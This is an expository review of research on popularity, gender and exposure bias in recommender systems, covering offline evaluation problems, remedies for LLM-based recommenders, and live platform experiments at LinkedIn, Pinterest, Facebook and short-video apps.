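In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, Smucker and Chamani (2025) pooled 22 sets of recommendations from different algorithms and asked 51 MovieLens users how interested they were in watching each film. The participants made 31,236 judgements, at about 20 seconds per film. One algorithm, which recommended the films with the most ratings, ranked in the middle of the 22 on a conventional offline test but among the worst when the participants judged the films. Part of the difference comes from the participants themselves, who had rated 1,425 films each on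 average, against 191 in a sample of other users, and so presumably knew most of the famous films already.

Researchers can also build a fairer test set by choosing at random which items people rate, so that a popular item is no more likely than an obscure one to enter the test. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes two widely used examples. For the Coat dataset, 300 people each rated 24 coats they chose themselves, which are used for training, and 16 random coats, which are used for testing. For Yahoo! R3, 5,400 users of a music service each rated ten random songs. The random showings in *KuaiRand* can also serve as a test set. Users responded to them in 12 recorded ways without knowing about the experiment, so the data capture natural behaviour instead of ratings made on request.

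These test sets are small or narrow. When each user rates 16 random coats out of 290 for the test, a list of ten recommended coats contains on average only about 0.55 coats that the user rated. For ten songs out of 1,000, the average is 0.1. The KuaiRec dataset avoids this problem by recording nearly every pairing of 1,411 users with 3,327 videos. But *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026), which uses KuaiRec, has to restrict its rankings to those videos, out of more than 10,000 in the full dataset.

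Parajuli and colleagues checked how closely ordinary offline tests agree with these better ones. They trained 97 versions of various recommenders on MovieLens and ranked them with an ordinary test, then again with the judgements that Smucker and Chamani had collected. Their main target was whether a model's top ten contained films that participants were very interested in. On that target, the best ordinary test had a Kendall's tau of 0.29. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, so 0.29 means that the two tests put a pair of models in the same order about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The highest figure for any target was 0.43, or about 72 percent.

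The two models that did best with the participants ranked only 22nd and 23rd, even in the ordinary tests that suited them most. Parajuli and colleagues also tried sampling the candidate films in proportion to their popularity. This helped slightly on the main target, but no test design was best on both MovieLens and KuaiRec. An offline test can therefore show that a remedy changed the lists, but it is a poor guide to whether users would prefer the new lists, especially when the difference in accuracy is small.

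### Changing the ratings and reordering the lists

Before training, engineers can resample the data to change how many examples each group contributes. During training, they can reweight the examples so that errors on some count more, as in propensity weighting. After training, they can subtract a penalty from the scores of popular items or re-rank the list of recommendations.

Most studies treat one bias at a time. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (Mansoury, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines two that reinforce each other. The first is popularity bias. In MovieLens-1M, about 20 percent of the films have about 65 percent of the ratings. The second is positivity bias, where high ratings are over-represented because people mostly rate things they expect to like. Mansoury and colleagues found that high ratings are concentrated on the popular items, so both biases make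 a model more likely to recommend those items.

To isolate the effect of this overlap, Mansoury and colleagues changed the top ratings of the most popular items to the lowest rating and left the number of ratings unchanged. The recommender then spread its recommendations over more items, but its measured accuracy fell. They note that some of this loss may come from the test set, which also favours popular items. The experiment shows that high ratings contribute to the over-exposure of popular items separately from the number of ratings. It is not a usable remedy, because it falsifies people's ratings.

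Their actual remedy replaces each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item:

percentile = 100 × position of the rating in the item's sorted list / (number of ratings + 1)

When several people give a film the same rating, all of their ratings get the last position that rating occupies in sorted order. If a much-loved film has the ratings 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, the fives become 90 and the four becomes 20. If another film has the ratings 2, 3, 3, 4, the four becomes 80, so a four counts for much more when it is high for that film.

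The method also discards useful information. If nine people all gave a film one star, each of those ratings would also become 90, because the formula ignores how high the ratings are overall. Most items get a mix of ratings, which limits the loss.

Mansoury and colleagues tested the method with six algorithms on ratings of books, films, local businesses and restaurants. It made exposure more equal in nearly every case, but its effect on accuracy varied. For one algorithm on the local business data, coverage rose by 17 percent and nDCG fell by 1.2 percent. For an algorithm that recommends what similar users liked, coverage of MovieLens films rose by 48 percent, coverage of the less popular films rose by 85 percent, and nDCG fell by 7.6 percent. On the book data, four of the six algorithms became both fairer and more accurate.

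The percentile step can also be combined with re-ranking, which picks the final ten items from a longer list of candidates. A longer list offers more neglected items to choose from but makes re-ranking slower and usually less accurate. On MovieLens, the re-ranker FairMatch alone reached a coverage of 25.3 percent with an nDCG of 0.068, choosing from 100 candidates per user. When the percentile step was applied first, FairMatch did better on both measures with only 20 candidates, reaching a coverage of 33.5 percent with an nDCG of 0.11.

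Exposure remained very unequal. On a scale where 1 means every item appears equally often, FairMatch scored 0.006 with the original ratings and 0.05 with percentiles. Ten recommendations for each of 6,040 users could have shown every film about 16 times, but nearly all of the recommendations went to a small set of films.

### How language models pick up a second set of biases

Some recent recommenders use a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. BIGRec, a common research system, puts a user's history into a prompt, has the model generate the title of the next item, and finds the closest matches in the catalogue. The model already has associations from pretraining, its first stage of training on a very large body of text. Engineers then usually adapt it with supervised fine-tuning, using examples that pair a user's history with the item the user chose next. This training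 raises the probability of the chosen item, so the model also learns the skew in the recorded choices.

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies of recommenders based on language models. It reports that language models without fine-tuning usually have weaker popularity bias than conventional recommenders, and that several studies have found that fine-tuning on recommendation data strengthens this bias. The stronger bias can spread to other recommenders, because some companies and researchers train them on data generated by language models.

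Language models also learn stereotypes in pretraining, and may suggest romances to women and action films to men if the prompt includes the user's gender. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that models can infer gender from a name or a viewing history, so deleting the label from the prompt doesn't solve the problem. Other studies in the survey found that language models favour popular news providers, newer items and items written by AI. The order of the candidates in the prompt can also affect the result, which doesn't usually happen with conventional recommenders.

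Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UFO*, tried to measure how the two sources of bias interact. For each film genre G, let R(G) be its share of recommendations divided by its share of users' histories, so that a value above 1 means the model recommends the genre too often. If the biases are small, then approximately

log R(G) = bias from pretraining + shift during fine-tuning

and the spread of this quantity across genres is

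Var(log R) = Var(pretraining) + Var(shift) + 2 Cov(pretraining, shift)

If the covariance is positive, fine-tuning tends to push each genre further in the direction the model already favoured. Zhang and colleagues estimated these terms for the language model Llama 2 on ten MovieLens genres. For seven of the ten, fine-tuning pushed in the same direction as pretraining, and the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.0008. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning amplifies existing bias, because it comes from one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the original model often produced long, irrelevant text, which makes its bias look stronger than it is.

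Fine-tuning can also make a model's output depend less on the user's history. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. Before fine-tuning, the task description and the user's history contributed about equally. Afterwards, the description contributed 4.69 times as much on a dataset of toys and 6.58 times as much on a dataset of clothing. Since the description is the same for everyone, the model becomes more likely to recommend items that fit the wording of the prompt but may not suit the user.

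### Balancing the examples by gender and age

If a fine-tuned model learns the skew in its examples, an obvious remedy is to choose the examples more evenly. Goksu and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They first had to get usable lists from the model, since a comparison between groups means little if the lists vary in length or include films that don't exist.

| Version | Hit rate at 10 (%) | Lists of exactly ten (%) | Items outside the catalogue (%) | Repeated items (%) |
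| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.47 | 0.06 | 2.08 | 3.12 |
| Same model, output restricted to catalogue titles | 7.43 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 4.86 |
| Restriction also applied in training | 9.89 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 10.56 |
| Varied prompt wording added | 10.67 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 8.01 |

All of these versions used tidied titles, such as "The Matrix (1999)" in place of the dataset's own "Matrix, The (1999)". Restoring the original titles raised the hit rate from 10.67 to 12.47 percent and coverage from 41.36 to 47.88 percent. Tidying may have hurt the results because it made 18.4 percent of the titles begin with the same word, which gives the model less information when it starts to write a title. Goksu and colleagues could not isolate the cause, because the change also affected the training text.

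They then balanced the training examples by gender or by age. The original data contained 20 examples from each of 4,995 users, 99,900 in all. Only 1,375 of the users were women, so 72 percent of the examples came from men. The gender-balanced version kept the same total but took half from each group, or about 36 examples per woman and 14 per man. Balancing by age, with users divided at 35, required a much smaller change, to about 23 examples per older user and 18 per younger one. In a separate test, they kept the original balance and added 7,683 questions and answers about the films' genres and plots.

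In the results below, the group gap compares hit rates when the prompt omits gender and age. The other measures test how the recommended list changes when the researchers add a gender or age label to the prompt and keep the history the same. They use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of films that two lists share divided by the number of distinct films across both lists. An overlap of 0.82 means that two lists of ten share nine films.

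| Training data | Hit rate at 10 (%) | Group gap (points) | Overlap of lists with and without a label | Difference between groups in that overlap | Overlap of lists for the two labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Gender** | | | | | |
| Original | 12.47 | 0.45 | 0.8312 | 0.0519 | 0.8110 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32 | 1.21 | 0.8240 | 0.0636 | 0.7918 |
| Film facts added | 12.24 | 0.10 | 0.8270 | 0.0291 | not reported |
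| **Age** | | | | | |
| Original | 12.47 | 0.69 | 0.8195 | 0.0017 | 0.8407 |
| Balanced by age | 12.39 | 0.38 | 0.8305 | 0.0077 | 0.8471 |
| Film facts added | 12.24 | 0.32 | 0.8201 | 0.0123 | not reported |

Balancing by gender lowered the hit rate by 1.15 points, widened the gap between men and women, and made the lists more sensitive to the gender label. Balancing by age narrowed the age gap from 0.69 to 0.38 points with almost no loss of accuracy, though the label now affected the two age groups less evenly. Adding film facts narrowed both gaps with a small loss of accuracy, but it also gave the model more training examples, so the facts themselves may not have caused the improvement.

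Goksu and colleagues do not explain why balancing by gender and balancing by age had such different effects. A plausible reason is that balancing by gender changed the data much more. It drew many more examples from a small group of women and discarded about a third of the examples from men, so the model saw less variety overall.

Chance could also explain a lot of this. With 3,620 men, 1,375 women and hit rates around 12 percent, the standard error of the gender gap is about one percentage point, and that of the age gap is nearly as large. None of the gaps in the table is clearly different from zero, so it is hard to say that any remedy narrowed or widened a real one. The fall in overall accuracy under gender balancing is more convincing, because it amounts to about 57 fewer hits. But Goksu and colleagues trained each version only once, and a second run might give somewhat different figures.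 Changing the format of the titles affected accuracy more than any fairness remedy did.

### Fine-tuning a model against its own mistakes

Preference fine-tuning trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. In self-play fine-tuning, the worse answers come from an earlier version of the model. UFO, the method Zhang and colleagues' paper is named after, treats the item the user chose as the better answer and the item the earlier version recommended as the worse one.

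Let i be the item the user chose, i′ the item the earlier version recommended, and r the probability that the current model gives an item divided by the probability that a reference model gives it. UFO minimises

log(1 + exp(−β [log r(i) − log r(i′)]))

where β sets how strongly the model responds. The loss falls when the model makes the real choice more likely relative to the recommended one. If the earlier version recommended blockbusters too often, then blockbusters turn up more often as i′ than as i, and training makes them less likely. The reference model is a blend of the earlier version and the original fine-tuned model, which limits the loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues repeat the process for three to five rounds.

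They tested UFO on MovieLens-1M, Steam game reviews and Amazon ratings of digital music. They sorted the items into five groups by popularity and compared each group's share of the top recommendations with its share of past choices. Each cell in the table shows the average difference between these shares, in percentage points, followed by the hit rate at 5, in percent.

| Method | MovieLens | Steam | Amazon music |
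| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIGRec, untreated | 8.66 / 3.10 | 5.74 / 9.26 | 10.19 / 2.42 |
| Reweighting | 7.70 / 2.98 | 5.04 / 8.89 | 8.55 / 2.37 |
| D3 (changes how the model generates titles) | 8.22 / 3.15 | 5.91 / 9.35 | 10.17 / 2.05 |
| RosePO (preference fine-tuning) | 7.32 / 2.66 | 4.84 / 9.64 | 8.26 / 2.26 |
| SPPO (self-play fine-tuning) | 6.28 / 3.57 | 4.10 / 10.43 | 8.03 / 2.74 |
| UFO | 5.96 / 3.73 | 3.75 / 10.77 | 7.88 / 2.94 |

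UFO reduced the average difference by 31 percent on MovieLens, 35 percent on Steam and 23 percent on Amazon music, compared with untreated BIGRec, and the hit rate rose each time. SPPO, an earlier self-play method, achieved most of this reduction. Compared with SPPO, UFO reduced the difference by a further 5, 9 and 2 percent. Reweighting reduced the difference by 11 to 16 percent and lowered the hit rate by 2 to 4 percent.

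These results depend on UFO's standard of fairness, which is the recommendation log. Zhang and colleagues argue that the popularity bias in the log "does not constitute unfairness". UFO can therefore remove the bias that a language model adds, but not the exposure bias and popularity bias already in the log. This standard also helps explain why accuracy and fairness improved together, since both scores rise when a model stays close to the log.

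Zhang and colleagues also tried training UFO to match the groups' shares in users' histories, the same shares their fairness measure uses for comparison. The average difference on MovieLens fell further, to 5.58 points, but the hit rate dropped to 2.38 percent, well below the untreated model's. They describe this version as cheating the measure, and a developer who reported only the fairness score would have chosen it.

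### Removing the influence of biased examples

Self-play requires several more rounds of training. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes FUDLR, a method that needs less computation. It estimates how the model would have turned out without certain training examples, then adjusts the model to match.

FUDLR first looks for examples whose removal should reduce a chosen measure of bias. It searches a random tenth of the training data and tries to keep the number of removals small and the loss of accuracy low. It then changes the model's parameters by approximately

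Δθ = (1/n) Σ H⁻¹ gₖ

where n is the number of training examples, gₖ is the gradient for removed example k, and the sum runs over all removed examples. The gradient shows how that example pulled on the parameters during training. H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training error curves around the current parameters, and its inverse converts the pull into a distance. To save time, Li and colleagues adjust only the last layer of a small set of weights added during fine-tuning.

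One test compared FUDLR with reweighting and with a re-ranker that penalises popular items, using BIGRec with Llama 3.1. The "long-tail share" is the percentage of the top five recommendations that come from the least popular 80 percent of items. "Games" is a set of Amazon video game ratings.

| Method | MovieLens hit rate at 5 (%) | MovieLens long-tail share (%) | Games hit rate at 5 (%) | Games long-tail share (%) | Hours on MovieLens |
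| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIGRec, untreated | 2.20 | 32.6 | 3.04 | 41.6 | 34.8 |
| Reweighting | 1.80 | 45.3 | 1.35 | 35.3 | 41.0 |
| Re-ranking | 1.02 | 40.8 | 1.56 | 39.2 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.84 | 50.1 | 1.26 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| FUDLR | 2.26 | 32.8 | 3.12 | 42.1 | 1.3 |

On MovieLens, the two conventional remedies greatly reduced popularity bias but also made recommendations much less accurate. Reweighting raised the long-tail share by 39 percent and lowered the hit rate by 18 percent. Using both raised the long-tail share by 54 percent and lowered the hit rate by 62 percent, though some of that loss may come from a test set that favours popular films. On the games data, the same remedies cut the hit rate by about half or more and also slightly reduced the long-tail share.

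FUDLR preserved accuracy but hardly changed the bias. The long-tail share rose by 0.2 percentage points on MovieLens and 0.5 on the games data. The higher hit rate on MovieLens amounts to 113 hits instead of 110 in 5,000 test cases. FUDLR takes 1.3 hours on top of the original fine-tuning, so its running time should be compared with the 41 hours that reweighting takes to retrain the model. When Li and colleagues optimized FUDLR for fairness alone, they found the usual trade-off with accuracy, as the long-tail share rose to 37.0 percent and the hit rate fell to 1.84 percent.

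The results for gender were mixed. With no gender label in the prompt, FUDLR reduced the gap between men's and women's hit rates at 20 from 0.93 to 0.58 percentage points. With a label, that gap grew from 0.07 to 0.50 points, although the gap in hit rates at 5 shrank from 0.33 to 0.01. Gaps this small can grow or shrink by chance, as can those in the study by Goksu and colleagues.

Li and colleagues also compared FUDLR's shortcut with a model retrained without the selected examples, in a test that targeted popularity and gender bias together. The hit rates at 5 differed by 0.28 percentage points and the long-tail shares by 0.73. Li and colleagues call these differences negligible, but they are larger than the improvements FUDLR made in the same test, which were 0.10 and 0.07 points. FUDLR's estimate is therefore too rough to show what removing the examples would achieve.

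UFO looks stronger than FUDLR on these figures, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Both papers start with BIGRec and MovieLens-1M, but the untreated system's hit rate at 5 is 3.10 percent in one and 2.20 percent in the other, because they use different versions of Llama and different samples. They also define popularity bias differently. Even reweighting, which both papers take from the same earlier study, lowers accuracy on MovieLens by 4 percent in one and 18 percent in the other. A company would have to test reweighting on its own service to find out how much it lowers accuracy there.

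### What a stored log leaves out

No user saw the lists that these remedies produced. When a study reports that niche films gained exposure, it means the films would have appeared more often if someone had used the system. It is impossible to tell from the log whether people would have watched those films, skipped them or left the site. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) warns that uncorrected bias in the test data can make offline results differ from those of live experiments. Parajuli and colleagues add that even complete and unbiased records might miss the effects of the interface, feedback loops and long-term satisfaction.

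The tests of language models also stop before the next round of data collection. UFO trains repeatedly on the same log, and FUDLR removes the influence of some biased examples only once. Neither test shows whether the correction would last once the system trains on data influenced by its own recommendations.

These measures are even more loosely connected to harm. A gap of half a percentage point in hit rates means the system guessed a hidden film slightly more often for one group than the other, and it is hard to see how that hurt anyone. An unfair share of exposure could cost a musician or a game developer income, but none of these studies measured sales or earnings. Their datasets cover films, books, music, games, videos, clothing, toys and local businesses, but not job openings, where missing a recommendation can do someone much more harm.

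## Experiments run by platforms on their own recommenders

In an A/B test, a platform gives a new ranking to randomly chosen users and compares their behavior with that of users who keep the old one. This shows how people respond to the new recommendations, which an offline test can't do because it shows only how a remedy changes them.

Platforms can run these tests on millions of people, which matters because many of the effects are small. If each group has n people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about √(2/n) standard deviations. That is 0.045 with 1,000 people per group, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05. With 100,000 per group it is 0.0045, and a difference of 0.05 would be unmistakable. Platforms can also change the real model and test it in their phone apps, whereas researchers working without a platform's consent usually have to alter the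 feed in a web browser.

Companies typically test a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a day-long workshop with 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute. Some companies also keep a holdback group, which doesn't get a team's new features for six to twelve months.

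### Fairer rankings on LinkedIn and Pinterest

One of the first live tests of fairness re-ranking took place in 2018 on LinkedIn Recruiter, a tool that recruiters use to search for candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the rule. For each search, the system works out what share of the qualified candidates are women and what share are men, counting everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria as qualified. The results then have to reflect those shares from the top down:

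minimum from group g in the top k results = p(g) × k, rounded down

Here p(g) is the group's share of the qualified candidates. If 40 percent of them are women, the first five results need at least two women and the first ten need at least four. The re-ranker fills the list one place at a time. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum, which is the same product rounded up.

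In a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of users, LinkedIn gave the re-ranked results to half of its Recruiter users. The share of searches that met the minimum at every position rose from 33 to 95 percent. Geyik and colleagues also report the average "skew" of the worse-represented gender in the top 100, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its target share. It rose from −0.259 to −0.011. With the natural logarithm in their formula, that gender's share rose from about 77 to 99 percent of its target. Their worked example seems to use base 10, which would put the starting figure at 55 percent. Recruiters sent about as many messages as before, and candidates accepted about as many. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all Recruiter users.

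The message counts cover all candidates together, so they don't show whether women heard from more recruiters or whether more of them got jobs. The rule also takes the qualified pool as given. If a recruiter's criteria exclude most women, the top results will include few women and still count as representative.

Pinterest later applied a similar idea to the skin tones in fashion and beauty images. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, measured the share of requests for which the top ten images included every range of skin tone, skipping images with no visible skin. Pinterest's first method simply took the best image from each range in turn. Its later method, a determinantal point process, weighs variety against predicted usefulness. It adds images one at a time, each time choosing the image i with the highest value of

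2θuᵢ + log det(S)

where uᵢ is the image's usefulness score, S is a table of similarities among image i and the images already chosen, and θ is a weight that the designers set. The determinant, det(S), approaches zero as the images become more alike. With one image already chosen and a similarity of s between it and the candidate, the determinant is 1 − s².

Suppose one candidate image has a usefulness of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9 to the image already chosen, while another has a usefulness of 0.7 and a similarity of 0. With θ at 1, the similar image has a value of 0.14 and the dissimilar one has 1.4, so the dissimilar image is chosen next. With θ at 10, the values are 16.3 and 14, so the similar image is chosen instead.

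Silva and colleagues report a series of tests that each lasted at least three weeks. Tests on search and related products had a few million users per group, and tests on new users' home feeds had hundreds of thousands. The table shows some of these tests.

| Where and when | Change tested | Compared with | Diversity measure | Engagement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, October 2020 | Taking turns | No diversification | +250% | Up |
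| Related products, September to November 2020 | Taking turns | No diversification | +270% | No clear change |
| New users' home feed, September 2021 | Taking turns | No diversification | +650% | No clear change |
| Related products, March to April 2022 | Weighing variety against usefulness | Taking turns | Small fall | Clicks and saves up more than 5% |
| Search, August 2022 | More varied candidates | Existing system | +14% | Up |
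| Related products, December 2022 to March 2023 | More varied candidates | Existing system | +1% | Not reported |

Pinterest published only relative changes, but because the measure cannot exceed 100 percent, we can calculate the highest possible starting value. Before the 2020 test, at most 29 percent of the searches showed every range of skin tone in the top ten. For new users' home feeds, the maximum is 13 percent.

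The last row shows that later stages of the pipeline can undo much of a remedy's effect. Variety rose by 8 percent among the candidates for related products but by only about 1 percent in the final list, because the ranking stage picked few of the added images. In the 2020 test of related products, the images people engaged with also became more varied, which suggests they did not just scroll past the new ones. Pinterest has since let users state preferences for skin tone, hair pattern and body type, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

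Re-ranking often lowered accuracy in offline tests, but neither LinkedIn nor Pinterest found any harm to its results in live tests. Offline tests may exaggerate the loss, since the records held back for testing are biased toward items the old system showed. Both companies also had many candidates of similar quality to choose from. But both sets of results come from the companies' own engineers, describing systems that the companies decided to launch.

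### Adding surveys and quality scores to engagement

LinkedIn and Pinterest changed the order of their lists without changing what their models predict. A platform can also change what its scoring formula rewards. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by experts convened by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, argues that platforms should optimise for long-term value to users, and that today's feeds and chronological ones are not the only options.

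Companies rank by engagement because it keeps people on the app. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed, their time on the site fell by 3 percent in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological timeline from 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which those users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. The ordinary feeds in such tests also rank by many other factors, and the chronological ones usually keep some quality filters, so the tests don't purely compare engagement ranking with time order.

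Engagement over a week can still be a poor guide to engagement over a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that after YouTube ranked sensational, low-quality videos lower, people were watching 0.5 percent less at three weeks but more than the holdout group by three months. Facebook removed some quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would probably have led either company to the wrong decision, even if it cared only about keeping its users.

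An item's quality score is the same no matter who sees it. With surveys, platforms instead ask a sample of users about a particular post, for example whether it was worth their time. Since few people answer, the platform trains a model to predict how other users would have answered and adds the prediction to the scoring formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. KGI, which also looked at smaller services, found the practice "far from pervasive".

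The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers. They can still be useful when averaged over many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. In another Facebook test, a model that predicted dislikes from small negative signals, such as clicking the X on a post, cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. Both results are changes in exposure and don't show whether people ended up better informed.

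Designers' values also re-enter through the choice of survey questions. Platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers match quality measures they already use. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Choosing questions this way could make an unpopular demotion look like something users had asked for. Several people at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this association.

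### Facebook's 2018 change of weights

In 2018 Facebook changed the weights in its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and exchanges between friends. The company said the change would benefit users, and it could test that claim because it kept a holdout group on the old ranking.

The experiment found small benefits. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being compared with a six-month holdout group. Cunningham and colleagues report from leaked documents that later analyses of satisfaction and the feed's perceived relevance gave results that were barely significant or not significant.

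Critics argue that the new weights did harm by rewarding posts that provoke people. Other leaked analyses found that the most engaging political and health content on Facebook was of low quality. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise the rank of political posts, which suggests that it had come to share the concern, at least for politics.

The holdout results cannot settle this dispute. If publishers and politicians started writing angrier posts because the new weights rewarded such posts, people in the holdout group would have seen them too. The two groups could then look alike even if the change had made the whole platform worse. Cunningham and colleagues note more generally that publishers report reacting to ranking changes in ways that tests on individual users don't capture. A test can also miss concentrated effects, since a 1 percent change in the average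 might be a 10 percent change for a tenth of the users.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran larger tests of political effects during the 2020 US presidential election. One experiment replaced the usual ranking with a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram, so the usual ranking had given users some protection from these posts. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Users saw less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events.

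In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues report an experiment that cut 23,377 users' exposure to content from people and pages that shared their politics by about a third. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitude measures the researchers had chosen in advance, which included affective polarization (the gap between people's warmth toward their own political side and toward the other), ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

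The other two experiments did not measurably change polarization either. Cunningham and colleagues put the effects of all three on such broad attitudes at less than 0.05 standard deviations. These results are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months does not noticeably change that person's politics, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone's feed changed for years. Political news was also only a small part of what people saw on Facebook, which limited the effect any change to the feed could have.

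Later critics have questioned how widely the results apply. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, points out that the participants had agreed to take part, so they may differ from other users and may have behaved differently because they knew about the study. A chronological feed also still reflects the user's own preferences, because it consists largely of posts from accounts they chose to follow. Others have pointed out that Meta had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election. These measures don't invalidate the comparison, but they may have made the algorithmic feed better than usual.

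### Replacing personal feeds with average content

Kalra's own experiment avoided several of these problems. It took place in 2023 on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Kalra calls the platform "TipTop" to keep it anonymous. About 2 million users lost their personalised feeds for most of the year, and 6 million served as a control group. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but did not know about this one. They rarely follow each other on TipTop, so their networks hardly affect what they see.

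TipTop's algorithm represents each user as a list of numbers describing their tastes. For the treatment group, the platform replaced these numbers with random ones drawn from around the control group's average, so these users saw roughly what an average user would see. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users who read Hindi, and used an automated classifier to identify toxic posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority.

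In the first month, the average user in the control group saw about 19 toxic posts, and the treatment cut this by 27 percent. Around half of the drop came from treated users using the app less. They viewed 14 percent fewer posts of all kinds and spent 35 percent less time on the app.

The overall result combines opposite effects on the users who had seen the most and the least toxic content before the experiment. Among those who had seen the most, users with personalised feeds saw 38 toxic posts in a month, and average feeds cut this by 49 percent. Among those who had seen the least, average feeds raised the number from 10 to 13. The algorithm had been filtering out toxic posts for these users, along with other posts they didn't care for. Banning personalisation would therefore expose them to more toxic posts.

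Users shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they saw, because they became more likely to share the ones they did see. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other apps, so some of the toxic viewing may have moved there. In surveys of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes did not differ between the groups, and Kalra could rule out differences of five percentage points or more. Only about 40 percent of people answered the telephone surveys, so this result is less certain than those from the platform's logs. Still, it agrees with Meta's results, even though this experiment took place in a different country, outside an election, and changed the feed much more.

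### Sleep reminders that raised late-night use

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to get its users to go to bed. It asked 28 celebrities to record videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that the campaign had the opposite effect.

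The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its registered users to the treatment group from April 29 to May 6. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system ranked sleep reminders by

score = usual score + b

where b is a small bonus. Every other video kept its usual score, and the bonus disappeared for good once the user had received a reminder. The campaign therefore boosted at most one video per person, on an app that serves the average user about 400 a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group.

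During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75 percent more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more overall. Only 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, along with 2.3 percent of the control group, who got it through the ordinary ranking. Luo and colleagues attribute the whole difference in use to the additional 16.2 percent of users who received a reminder because of the bonus. On that basis, a reminder raised these users' late-night use by about 93 percent and their overall use by 13.5 percent.

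Two checks support the conclusion that the bonus caused the increase. Users who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no effect, and time spent on live broadcasts, which the bonus did not apply to, stayed the same.

The increase outlasted the campaign and its bonus. Overall use stayed 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

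Luo and colleagues think the reminders retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and got little evidence to correct the estimate. They also suggest that the platform changes its recommendations only when new evidence is strong enough. The bonus changed this by showing celebrity videos to people who would not otherwise have seen them. When they watched, their responses became training data, and the updated system recommended more videos of related kinds. These recommendations matched their tastes better and kept them on the app for longer.

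The platform had, in effect, run a small exploration campaign, similar to the random showings that correct exposure bias. But the recommender was designed to maximise engagement, so the improved data made it more effective at keeping people awake.

The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from changes in the feed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9 percent and the share for anime rose by 2.5 percent, while the shares for news and books fell. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. People also became more likely to watch what the system showed them in almost every category. This increase was not concentrated in categories related to celebrities, where it should have been if the reminders had merely advertised celebrities.

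These results are open to doubt, partly because the changes in the feed were tiny in absolute terms, with games going from 3.92 to about 4.07 percent of recommendations. Celebrity videos, which the system had supposedly neglected, gained only 0.6 percent after the campaign. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. People who stayed up late during the campaign might also have kept doing so, which could have changed the mix of videos because late-night viewers want different things. Luo and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because it would not account for changes across so many categories, but they didn't have the access to the model needed to settle the matter.

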